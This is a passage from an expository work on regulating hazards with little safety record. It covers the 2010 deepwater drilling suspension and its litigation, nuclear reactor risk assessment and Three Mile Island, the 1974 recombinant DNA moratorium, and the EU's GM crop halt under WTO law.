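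The result depends on how pessimistic the analyst is. At the upper limit of one blowout in 840 wells, the chance of another among 50 to 100 wells rises to between 6% and 12%, and the expected damage rises nearly fivefold. There were two reasons for pessimism in July 2010. The relief wells had revealed faults in both blowout preventers, and a second spill could have done more harm than the first because the ships were already in use. These temporary reasons made a reasonable case for stopping exploratory drilling until BP had sealed Macondo, and a weaker case for also stopping wells in familiar reservoirs.

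The law also required less evidence for a pause than for a permanent ban. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which governs drilling in federal waters, let the Secretary suspend operations if there was a "threat" of serious, irreparable or immediate harm, without having to weigh the economic costs. To cancel a lease, he had to hold a hearing and find that the activity would probably cause serious harm, that the threat would not fade within a reasonable time, and that cancelling had more advantages than continuing. Evidence from a short safety record can meet the first standard much more easily than the second.

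Flournoy and colleagues consider the second standard so demanding that it is almost useless. They want regulators to act on reasonable evidence without waiting for full scientific proof, especially where the harm would be irreversible. That principle supports some restriction in a case like this, but it doesn't settle which wells to stop or for how long.

### How the suspension and the lawsuit ended

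BP contained the well on 15 July and permanently sealed it on 19 September. Salazar lifted the suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early, and gave his reasons in the Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*. Two new rules covered the suspected causes of the accident, including well design, drilling fluids and the testing of preventers, and required every operator to have a safety management programme. The large oil companies had committed $1 billion to a containment system, and most of the clean-up equipment was available again.

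Before drilling could resume, each operator had to have written, enforceable commitments that containment equipment would be available promptly after a blowout. Its chief executive had to certify that it complied with all the regulations, including the new ones. The regulator also planned to inspect every deepwater operation first, with tests of the blowout preventer. These conditions were much the same as those of the early-exit option that Salazar had turned down in July.

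The government ended the pause while the investigations were still under way, without a full account of what had gone wrong at Macondo. This was defensible because the department had learned enough to deal with the suspected causes, and the capping of the well and the new commitments on containment had largely removed two of its three reasons for the pause.

The courts never decided whether the first suspension had been lawful. In September, the Fifth Circuit dismissed the government's appeal as moot in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), because Salazar had already withdrawn the order that Feldman had blocked. Judge Dennis dissented, arguing that the court had a duty to decide the case and that it had a record of almost 4,000 pages before it.

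Feldman later held the government in civil contempt for how it went about restoring the moratorium, and awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal fees and costs. The Fifth Circuit reversed him in November 2012 and issued a revised opinion with the same result in April 2013. Southwick explained that Feldman's injunction rested on the department's failure to justify the first suspension and did not forbid a new one, even an identical one. He added that the case would have been very different if Feldman had found that the department lacked the power to impose such a moratorium. Judge Elrod dissented, arguing that the majority had given too little deference to Feldman's findings. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in December 2013 (SCOTUSblog, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Jewell*, 2013).

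None of these rulings settled whether the second suspension was lawful. The companies' complaint concerned only the first, as Feldman recognised, and Salazar lifted the second before the case could go further. Feldman expressed doubts about the second suspension. The government said it had relied on 618 new documents, but he observed that material available before 28 May had anticipated nearly every statement in the July order. If he was right, the government had changed its explanation more than its evidence. Under the arbitrary and capricious test, a better explanation can be enough to save a decision, so the case is a poor guide to how much evidence a moratorium needs.

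### Rules and record since 2010

The Interior Department adopted a broad well control rule in 2016, relaxed parts of it in 2019 and tightened some of them again in 2023. In April 2025 it loosened a limit on production in the Wilcox, a deep formation in the Gulf, by allowing reservoirs to share a well if their pressures differ by up to 1,500 pounds per square inch, compared with 200 before.

By 2025, no later blowout in US waters had come close to Macondo in size, but this does not greatly lower the statistical upper limit on the rate of such blowouts. In 2009, companies drilled 331 wells in the whole Gulf, at all depths. Even if they had drilled that many in deep water alone each year from 2011 to 2025, the total number of deepwater wells would have grown only from about 4,000 to 9,000. With Macondo as the one large blowout, the limit would be about one in 1,900 wells. The case that deepwater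 drilling has become safer therefore depends much more on better preventers, stricter tests and ready-to-use containment equipment than on the number of years without another disaster.

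## Nuclear reactors and the risks their record could not show

Oil companies had drilled nearly 4,000 deepwater wells before Macondo. The American nuclear industry had a much shorter record in 1975. Its commercial water-cooled reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a case of melted fuel. By the rule of three, the rate of core melts was below about one in 67 reactor-years. Officials expected 100 reactors by 1980, which at that maximum rate would average three melts every two years. The record could not rule this out, so regulators relied on engineering judgment, small-scale tests and, from 1975, a calculation of how often a core would melt. For some years they also limited the size of new reactors.

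### Larger reactors and less certain containment

A power reactor splits uranium atoms to boil water, and the steam drives a turbine. About a third of the heat becomes electricity. After the reactor shuts down, radioactive fragments in the fuel keep producing heat, which can melt the core if cooling fails. If a pipe breaks, an emergency core cooling system pumps in water. A containment building around the reactor is the last barrier keeping radioactivity from escaping.

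Dresden 1, which opened in Illinois in 1960, produced about 200 megawatts of electricity. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority ordered two reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts each for Browns Ferry in Alabama, when no commercial reactor in the country was half that size. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over as regulator. The AEC's *Power Levels of Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (1973) describes plant sizes rising from about 600 megawatts in 1965 to just over 1,300 in 1973. At the end of 1973, the first plants of 1,100 megawatts were only starting up.

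The early reactors had run well, but their record was weak evidence that larger ones would be safe. According to the NRC's official history, experts had been confident that a small reactor's containment building would hold even if the core melted through its steel vessel. Larger cores produced more heat after shutdown, and manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core could breach containment if emergency cooling failed. Public safety now depended mainly on emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested.

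In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a nine-inch model core with electricity, let its cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. A power reactor's core is 144 inches long. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in layout as well as size, so the result was weak evidence that real emergency systems would fail, but it was stronger evidence against engineers' methods for predicting how those systems would behave, because nobody had expected it.

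The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could produce, which meant some plants might have to run at lower power. Critics wanted the AEC to stop licensing reactors and shut down the 11 plants then operating.

### A ceiling on reactor size

In March 1973 the AEC announced that it would no longer review applications for reactors that produced more than 3,800 megawatts of heat, or about 1,300 megawatts of electricity, which was close to the output of the largest designs of the time. Each increase in size had brought design changes that took more staff time to review, and the AEC wanted more standardized plants. It also wanted experience with building and running large plants before anyone built larger ones. In a revised version that December, the AEC (1973)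 ruled out applications for larger reactors until at least January 1979 and promised to study the operating history of large plants before it raised the limit.

This restriction was much narrower than a moratorium. Companies could keep running their plants and build new ones up to about the largest size then on offer, but no larger. The AEC also specified the earliest date it would reconsider the limit and what evidence it would examine then.

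The largest reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years by September 1978, according to *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). With no core melts in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one core melt per 100 reactor-years. The pause in growth could therefore reveal common faults in large plants, but it could not show that core melts were rare.

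The NRC kept the ceiling longer than it was needed, withdrawing it only in July 2007. By then the agency had approved designs above 3,800 megawatts. The withdrawal notice, *Regulatory Guide* (2007), cites the experience gained since 1979. American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978, so it is hard to tell how much the ceiling itself held back larger reactors.

### A calculation in place of a record

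In 1957 a government study estimated that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage if emergency cooling and containment both failed. The study contained no calculation of how likely such an accident was. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts, put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

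The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, replaced the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study. His team used a method now called probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a rare accident down into steps common enough to have a record.

The team started with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and drew an event tree, which branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. For each system they then drew a fault tree, which traces that system's failure back to the combinations of broken parts, operator errors and maintenance mistakes that could cause it. Engineers had data on how often pumps, pipes and valves fail, though much of it came from other industries.

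The team added up all the paths to a melted core and got a rate of about one in 20,000 reactor-years, some 300 times lower than the limit from the operating record. To estimate severity, they combined the possible releases of radioactivity with data on weather and population. They estimated that about one core melt in 150 would kill ten or more people soon afterwards, and one in 5,000 would kill at least 1,000. According to the executive summary, an accident that killed 1,000 people at any of 100 reactors was about as likely as a meteorite that did so. The comparison left out later deaths from cancer.

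### A small fault tree

Suppose that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The emergency system has two pumps, either of which can cool the core, and both draw water through one valve. Each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the valve sticks once in 10,000. The system fails if both pumps fail or if the valve sticks. If these failures are independent, the probability is about

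0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0002

Multiplying by the rate of pipe breaks gives one core melt in five million reactor-years.

Now suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood in the room where they stand or the same mistake by a maintenance crew. Of each pump's failure probability of 0.01, this shared cause accounts for 0.001, which leaves 0.009 for independent failures. The probability of losing both pumps is then

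0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108

With the valve included, the system fails about 0.12% of the time, and the core melts once in about 850,000 reactor-years, six times as often as before. Testing each pump individually would not reveal the difference, because each still fails once in 100 attempts. A third pump would almost halve the rate of core melts if failures were independent, but with the shared cause it would reduce the rate by only about 7%, because the flood would disable that pump too.

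### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study's calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed an outside group, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review them. The group considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely, but could not tell whether the calculated rate of core melts was too high or too low. The study gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in each direction, so its range for core melts ran from one in 4,000 reactor-years to one in 100,000. The reviewers were sure this range was too narrow but did not offer a wider one.

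They found errors in both directions. The study ignored operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which made reactors look more dangerous. Its weak treatment of common-cause failures could make them look safer. Control rods, for example, stop the chain reaction when they enter the core, and the probability that a single rod would fail to enter was one in 10,000. If rods failed independently, three neighbouring rods would all fail once in a trillion attempts. If one single-rod failure in 100 came from a fault that affected all the rods, the figure would be one in a million. The study took the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion.

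Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two figures gives about one in two million, 500 times higher. They preferred to report upper and lower limits instead of a single number. But for the whole shutdown system, operating experience suggested a smaller error. In 659 reactor-years of American and foreign operation, one test had found the system inoperable, at a reactor in Germany. The resulting estimate of failures per attempted shutdown was four to five times the study's.

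Fault trees also omit failures that nobody has thought of or that analysts have dismissed. In March 1975 a fire at Browns Ferry damaged electrical cables and disabled several safety systems that engineers had treated as independent. Workers improvised a supply of cooling water and saved the core. The main part of the study had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents, but an appendix gave a probability of one in 300 that this fire would have melted the core.

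Lewis and colleagues objected to how the study reached that figure. The last four pressure relief valves had failed five and a half hours into the fire. The study treated this time as random, which implied a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. In fact, they failed because their shared air supply ran out. The reviewers remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that had travelled 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have a 15% chance of travelling 500 on the next. Feynman later raised a similar objection to how NASA interpreted the damage to the Shuttle's O-rings.

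The study's defenders accepted part of the criticism. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the error range was too small by a factor of 13, and that the average rate was probably 12 times too high and at most four times too low. Frank von Hippel, one of the Lewis reviewers, was more sceptical than his colleagues and doubted that any such calculation could give high confidence that the rate of core melts was well below the limit inferred from experience.

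### Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island Unit 2, a reactor in Pennsylvania, had been in commercial service for three months when the main pumps feeding water to its steam generators stopped on 28 March 1979. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped. The reactor produced about 2,800 megawatts of heat, well below the AEC's ceiling, so that limit could not have prevented the accident.

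American reactors had run for roughly 440 reactor-years by the end of 1979. At the study's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about 2%. At the pessimistic end of the study's range, it was about 10%. The accident therefore suggested that the calculated rate was too low, but one event was not enough to determine by how much.

The study had done better at ranking the dangers. It had found that small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances that require the reactor to shut down) contributed a lot to the risk, and the Lewis review had criticized the NRC for not reflecting this in its priorities. The accident at Three Mile Island involved all three. The NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979, but the accident made the study relevant again, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*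 (2011).

The Lewis review had also recommended more analysis of near misses. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 reports of faults at American reactors between 1969 and 1979. They identified 169 events that could have formed part of a serious accident, and used event trees to estimate how likely each had been to lead to severe core damage. Together, these estimates implied one such accident every 220 to 590 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the 1975 study's rate for core melts. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of that rate, and the fire at Browns Ferry was another main contributor.

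This estimate was also very uncertain. The report's preface warned that it could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. Many of the underlying failure rates were within a factor of ten of those in the 1975 study. A follow-up, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, found signs of a lower rate of core damage in 1980 and 1981, after operators had made changes in response to the accident.

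### The worldwide record

Power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years would predict about one. Cores have melted in three major accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, where three reactors melted down. Some analysts also count partial melts at small or early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

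| What the analyst counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Major accidents | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Those reactors and the four partial melts | 9 | 1 in 2,200 |

If the true rate were one in 20,000 and accidents were independent, the chance of three or more would be 8%, and the chance of five or more would be 0.4%. A single tsunami flooded the backup power supplies of all three reactors at Fukushima, so their failures were not independent. They count as one event when estimating how often accidents begin, but all three cores matter when estimating how much harm accidents do.

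Analysts also disagree about which reactors are relevant. WASH-1400 covered American water-cooled designs, and Chernobyl's reactor was very different, with a graphite core and no full containment building. The United States has had one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years. At the rate WASH-1400 calculated, the chance of at least one in that time is 22%, so the American record is compatible with that rate.

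About 4,500 of those reactor-years have come since Three Mile Island, without another core melt. At even the lower of Minarick and Kukielka's two rates, there would have been seven or eight severe accidents in that time. Their estimate was too high, or reactors became much safer after 1979, or both, and the accident record doesn't show which.

Defenders of risk assessment argue that old accidents are poor evidence about present reactors, because operators fix the faults that accidents and calculations reveal. The 1975 study warned against applying its rate to the reactors of 2000, which it predicted would be safer. It also helped make reactors safer by identifying a check valve problem as the largest contributor to core melts in one of the two reactor types it studied. By 1978, the plants with that problem had dealt with it.

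The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, replies that risk studies leave out known dangers. It says they assume that ageing does no damage, that reactor vessels cannot fail, and that workers make fewer mistakes than they really do. The group points to Yankee Rowe, a Massachusetts plant that closed because its vessel had become brittle. Lewis and colleagues had already singled out vessel failure as a case where analysts had no experience to support their judgment. These omissions mostly undermine claims about the total risk. Analysts can still use a risk assessment to find a bad valve when its estimate of the total risk is wrong, so risk assessment is more reliable as a guide to repairs than as proof that accidents are rare.

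### Licensing a reactor that nobody has run

Several companies now want to build reactors that are cooled by molten salt, liquid sodium or helium and have little or no commercial record. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.43(e), covers designs that differ significantly from the water-cooled reactors licensed before 1997 or rely on new kinds of safety feature. The developer must demonstrate, through analysis, tests, experience or a combination of these, that each safety feature will work and that the features' effects on one another are acceptable. The developer also needs enough data to check its computer models under normal conditions, disturbances and accidents. The Idaho tests had shown the need for such checks.

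Alternatively, the developer can test a prototype. In this form of staged deployment, the NRC may add requirements for the prototype's site, safety features or operation to protect the public during testing.

American regulators accepted evidence of this kind long before the present rule. In 1959 the AEC considered a reactor for Piqua, Ohio, that would be cooled by an organic liquid. The AEC's *City of Piqua, Ohio, Power Reactor Project* cites a 12-megawatt test reactor that had produced 1,400 megawatt-days of heat under similar conditions, or about 117 days at full power. A test of that length provides little evidence about slow processes. Piqua ran from 1963 until 1966, by which time carbon deposits from the coolant had fouled its core.

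More recently, the company NuScale used an electrically heated model, a third of the height of its small reactor, to test the natural circulation of cooling water. The NRC certified the design in 2023, before anyone had built the reactor. NuScale could draw on decades of experience with water-cooled reactors, while developers of molten-salt designs mostly lack comparable experience.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. He also ordered a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or Defense has tested. The NRC would not reexamine risks that those departments had already addressed. In 2026 the NRC finalized Part 53, an alternative set of licensing rules for advanced reactors that gives risk assessment a larger role. Developers can still support their designs with analysis, tests, prototypes or operating experience.

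The faster route makes government test reactors more important as evidence. They can reveal design errors and show whether the computer models are accurate, but they add very little operating time. If three test reactors each ran for a year without an accident, they would add three reactor-years. By the rule of three, that record would exclude only accident rates above about one per reactor-year.

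## Genetic engineering in the laboratory and in the field

Molecular biologists had almost no safety record to learn from when they halted some of their own experiments in 1974, whereas nuclear regulators in that decade had a few hundred reactor-years of operation. The biologists had only recently learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins pieces of DNA from different organisms, and they knew of no one who had fallen ill from it. Their moratorium lasted seven months. In the late 1990s, European governments stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops for more than five years, again without a known accident.

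### The moratorium of 1974

Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. Researchers cut a plasmid open with an enzyme, insert DNA from another species and put the plasmid back into a bacterium, which copies the plasmid each time it divides. The usual host was K-12, a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease.

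In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to work with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object to putting such genes into a bacterium that grows in people. Berg gave up that part of the plan. Two years later, colleagues simplified the technique so much that almost any laboratory could use it. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg began to get calls from scientists who wanted materials for what he considered horror experiments and who had not thought about the dangers.

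In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, which might spread cancer through gut bacteria. They asked only that researchers think carefully about work with other animal DNA.

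The signatories wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They proposed that, during the pause, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) oversee experiments to evaluate the hazards, and that an international meeting review the evidence early the next year. In the worked example on the value of waiting, a pause was worthwhile only if somebody had a study likely to reveal the flaw. The signatories had at least named the studies they wanted, though nobody could tell how much those studies would reveal.

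SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, but Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, reports that by 1977 there was no sign of related illness among the millions of people who had received it. This was some reassurance about the virus itself, but weaker evidence about gut bacteria that might carry its genes indefinitely.

### Asilomar and the rules on containment

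About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the moratorium. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH that year, describes their frustration that answers about the risks would have to come from the same experiments they thought hazardous. On the last morning, Berg asked for a vote on a provisional statement. Only four or five people opposed it, including James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had signed the 1974 letter.

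The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most recombinant DNA work go ahead, with barriers as strong as the estimated risk required. It advised laboratories to start with strict standards and revise them as they learned more. It also advised postponing a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, those with toxin genes, and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products.

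In June 1976, NIH turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines, which it described as stricter than the Asilomar statement (NIH, 1976). The guidelines set levels of physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory, to P4, an isolated facility of the kind used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment relied on hosts that could hardly live outside the laboratory. EK1 was standard K-12 with suitable plasmids or viruses. In an EK2 system, no more than about one in 100 million copies of the inserted DNA could survive outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 required tests in animals and other environments to confirm this.

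The table gives the levels for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers insert random fragments of an organism's whole DNA.

| Source of the inserted DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P3 or P4 | EK3 with P3, EK2 with P4 |

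Primate DNA ranked highest because it was the most likely to contain hidden viruses that infect people, or genes that might act in the human body. Singer explains that a researcher who had purified a fragment to 99% and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes could go down one step on either scale. No EK3 system existed in January 1977, so shotgun work with primate DNA had to be done in one of the few P4 laboratories.

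Using both physical and biological containment reduced the risk that a single failure would defeat both. A worker who spills a culture breaches the physical containment, but the spill does not make the bacteria better able to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines at first bound only laboratories that the NIH funded, and later also those that other federal agencies funded. Congress considered 16 bills to regulate the research in 1977 but passed none. Many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

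It is uncertain how much the barriers would have helped in a real emergency. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that safety procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. The procedures would remove half the harm if an outbreak gave people a brief stomach ache, but if a single outbreak would devastate civilization, they would only postpone it by about a month. Grace adds that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their makers believed.

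### Testing the feared mechanism

The best-known risk-assessment experiments used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents but does not appear to infect people. In a maximum-containment laboratory, a team that included Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH inserted the virus's DNA into weakened *E. coli*, then gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or injection to test whether bacteria could pass on a tumour virus this way. No mice became infected when the bacteria carried a single copy of the viral DNA.

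A companion study, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), tested the viral DNA without any bacteria. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. A typical infective dose of injected DNA was between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram, but mice that ate micrograms of it, at least 1,000 times as much, did not become infected.

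However, mice did become infected after injections of bacterial viruses carrying two joined copies of the polyoma DNA, though these viruses were far less infectious than polyoma itself. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in 1979 that the experiments had not assessed all the risks, and they were right that one virus in one kind of host could not represent every experiment. But the tests were more informative than one would expect from the number of mice, because the researchers had chosen a virus and an animal in which infection would have been easy to see.

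At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that the K-12 strain itself was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease. Talbot (1983) reports in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that in December 1978 NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least worrying entirely. NIH then amended the rules about every three months, mostly to relax them further.

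NIH could relax the rules because researchers had learned that the steps from a laboratory accident to an epidemic were much less likely than they had feared. The accident record alone could not have justified these changes. By about 1978, biologists had completed more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and seen no harm. By the rule of three, that record could not rule out a rate of harm as high as about one study in 83, which offers little reassurance if the harm might be an epidemic.

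The safety record is longer now. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report millions of experiments in 20 years without a documented hazard to public health. Three million would lower the upper limit on the rate of harm to one per million experiments, at least for harms that people would have noticed and traced to their source.

### Whether the alarm was justified

Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". The microbiologist Bernard Davis made a better argument, that natural selection would work against recombinant organisms because a bacterium carrying useless foreign genes competes poorly with its relatives. In October 1977, Berg himself wrote that the evidence did not support his initial fears.

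The good outcome does not show that the pause was a mistake. The signatories never claimed that disaster was likely, and a small chance of a severe and irreversible accident can justify a precaution that delays little research. Grace reports that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors in 1975 should have known better. The moratorium delayed only two types of experiment, for seven months. The strict rules that followed are harder to defend, especially for the 18 months between the Falmouth workshop and the first real relaxation.

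People who thought the rules too weak also had reasonable arguments. *E. coli* was a worrying choice of host because it can live in the gut. In 1976 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) attributed this point to those who saw real danger in the research. Activists and some biologists objected that the scientists were judging their own work. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* argued that experts disagreed about the risks partly because their values differed. At Asilomar, the law professor Alexander Capron told the participants that society should decide how to weigh risks against benefits.

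The organizers had also left important subjects off the agenda, including biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Berg and Singer reply that the organizers did so deliberately, because they had little time and such uses seemed remote, while the danger to health was urgent. They also credit the scientists' openness with avoiding restrictive laws and winning rules that officials could relax as knowledge grew. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy, thinks instead that the conference may have made it harder for scientists to consider public concerns around the world (Ford School, *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, 2025).

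In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended P3 and P4 experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents studied them. None of the members had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. Outsiders who examined the laboratory hazards thus came to nearly the same conclusion as the scientists. The council had not asked them about weapons or human engineering, on which they might have disagreed more.

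### Europe stops approving crops

The 1976 guidelines prohibited the deliberate release of recombinant organisms. A field cannot provide physical containment equivalent to that of a P4 laboratory. Biological containment is mostly impossible too, because a useful crop has to grow well outdoors. *Regulating Biotechnology Research* (1987) explains that regulators must decide whether the risks of a release are acceptable, but cannot fully assess them until the experiment is over.

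American farmers began large-scale planting of GM crops in 1996. Most tolerated a weedkiller or made a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that kills certain insects. Europeans worried about new allergens and toxins, harm to other insects, and the spread of genes to wild plants. Many also distrusted official reassurances, because British ministers had said for years that beef was safe before admitting in 1996 that "mad cow" disease had probably infected people.

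The European Union approved GM crops one at a time, after a scientific review and then a vote by governments. It approved none between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The pause, which no EU institution formally adopted as a moratorium, ended when the new rules were in force and the European Commission allowed imports of a Bt sweetcorn.

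GM planting continued to grow outside Europe, and the worldwide area rose from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004, according to an industry-supported organization that tracks it. Europe could therefore learn from other countries' experience with the crops. But European wildlife depends heavily on farmland, so the American record was better evidence about food safety than about effects on the countryside.

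In Britain, seed companies agreed not to plant GM crops commercially while researchers ran the Farm Scale Evaluations, which compared herbicide-tolerant crops with conventional ones in split fields, using 60 to 70 fields for each crop. The results for spring-sown crops came out in October 2003. The GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds than the conventional crops, and fewer of some insects that depend on them, while the GM maize had more. The weedkillers farmers used with each crop caused these differences, rather than the inserted genes. The government then opposed growing the beet and rape and accepted the maize with conditions.

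### What trade law permits when evidence is insufficient

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the European halt at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. It normally requires governments to base such rules on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 makes an exception for provisional measures, and the WTO's Appellate Body held in 1999, in a case about Japanese fruit imports, that a government must meet four conditions to use it:

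- the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient;
- the government bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available;
- it seeks the additional information necessary for a more objective assessment of the risk;
- it reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

In a 2003 case about apples, the Appellate Body added that evidence is insufficient only when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, so scientific uncertainty alone does not make it insufficient. A regulator may have plenty of evidence and still be unsure what it means, but can then carry out an assessment that includes the uncertainty.

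The panel in the GM dispute, *EC–Biotech*, reported in September 2006. It found that the EU had a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, although the EU denied this. But it held that the moratorium was a decision about how to run the approval procedure, not itself a food or plant safety measure. The EU therefore did not need a risk assessment for it, and Article 5.7 did not apply. The EU had instead broken a separate duty to complete approval procedures without undue delay. The panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined.

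The EU had argued that the science was still developing and that new legislation was on its way, but the panel accepted neither as a reason to leave applications undecided. Regulators who lacked evidence could refuse an application, approve it with conditions or adopt a provisional measure under Article 5.7. The panel expressly did not decide whether the crops were safe.

The national bans failed for a different reason. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had imposed nine bans on GM crops that the EU had already approved. The panel treated the bans as safety measures, so they needed either a risk assessment or the protection of Article 5.7. None of the six governments had produced a risk assessment that supported a ban. The EU's own scientific committees had assessed the crops, and had reviewed the governments' objections without changing their conclusions. Since the evidence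 had been sufficient for those assessments, the bans failed the first condition of Article 5.7, and the panel did not need to consider the other three.

This reading makes Article 5.7 hard to use once any competent body has completed an assessment, even if another government has good reason to doubt it. In 2008, however, the Appellate Body held in a dispute about hormone-treated beef that new findings could make once-sufficient evidence insufficient, even if they did not overturn the older science.

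The 1974 moratorium would have done well under the four conditions, although it was not a trade measure. The scientists who proposed it had few data, but they explained what they did know, asked for hazard experiments and arranged a review within months. The European halt had no comparable research programme. The governments that blocked approvals were waiting mainly for rules on labelling and traceability, which can give consumers a choice but cannot show whether a crop is harmful.

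### Weak and strong precaution

The EU also invoked the precautionary principle, and the panel declined to decide whether it was a general principle of international law. One difficulty with the principle is that people use its name for very different rules.

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. The best objection is that this rules out one bad argument for inaction but does not specify how much evidence of a threat is necessary or which measures are worth their cost. People who want a ban and people who want a label can both accept it. It is still useful against officials who treat the absence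 of recorded accidents as proof of safety.

In 1998, a group of scientists and activists adopted a strong version of the precautionary principle at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They held that when an activity threatens harm, people should take precautions even if cause and effect are not fully established, and that those who propose the activity should bear the burden of proof. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a principle forbids every option, because restrictions also have risks and a ban would itself have to wait for proof that it was harmless. A strict rule in 1974 could have delayed human insulin made by bacteria, which reached patients in 1982.

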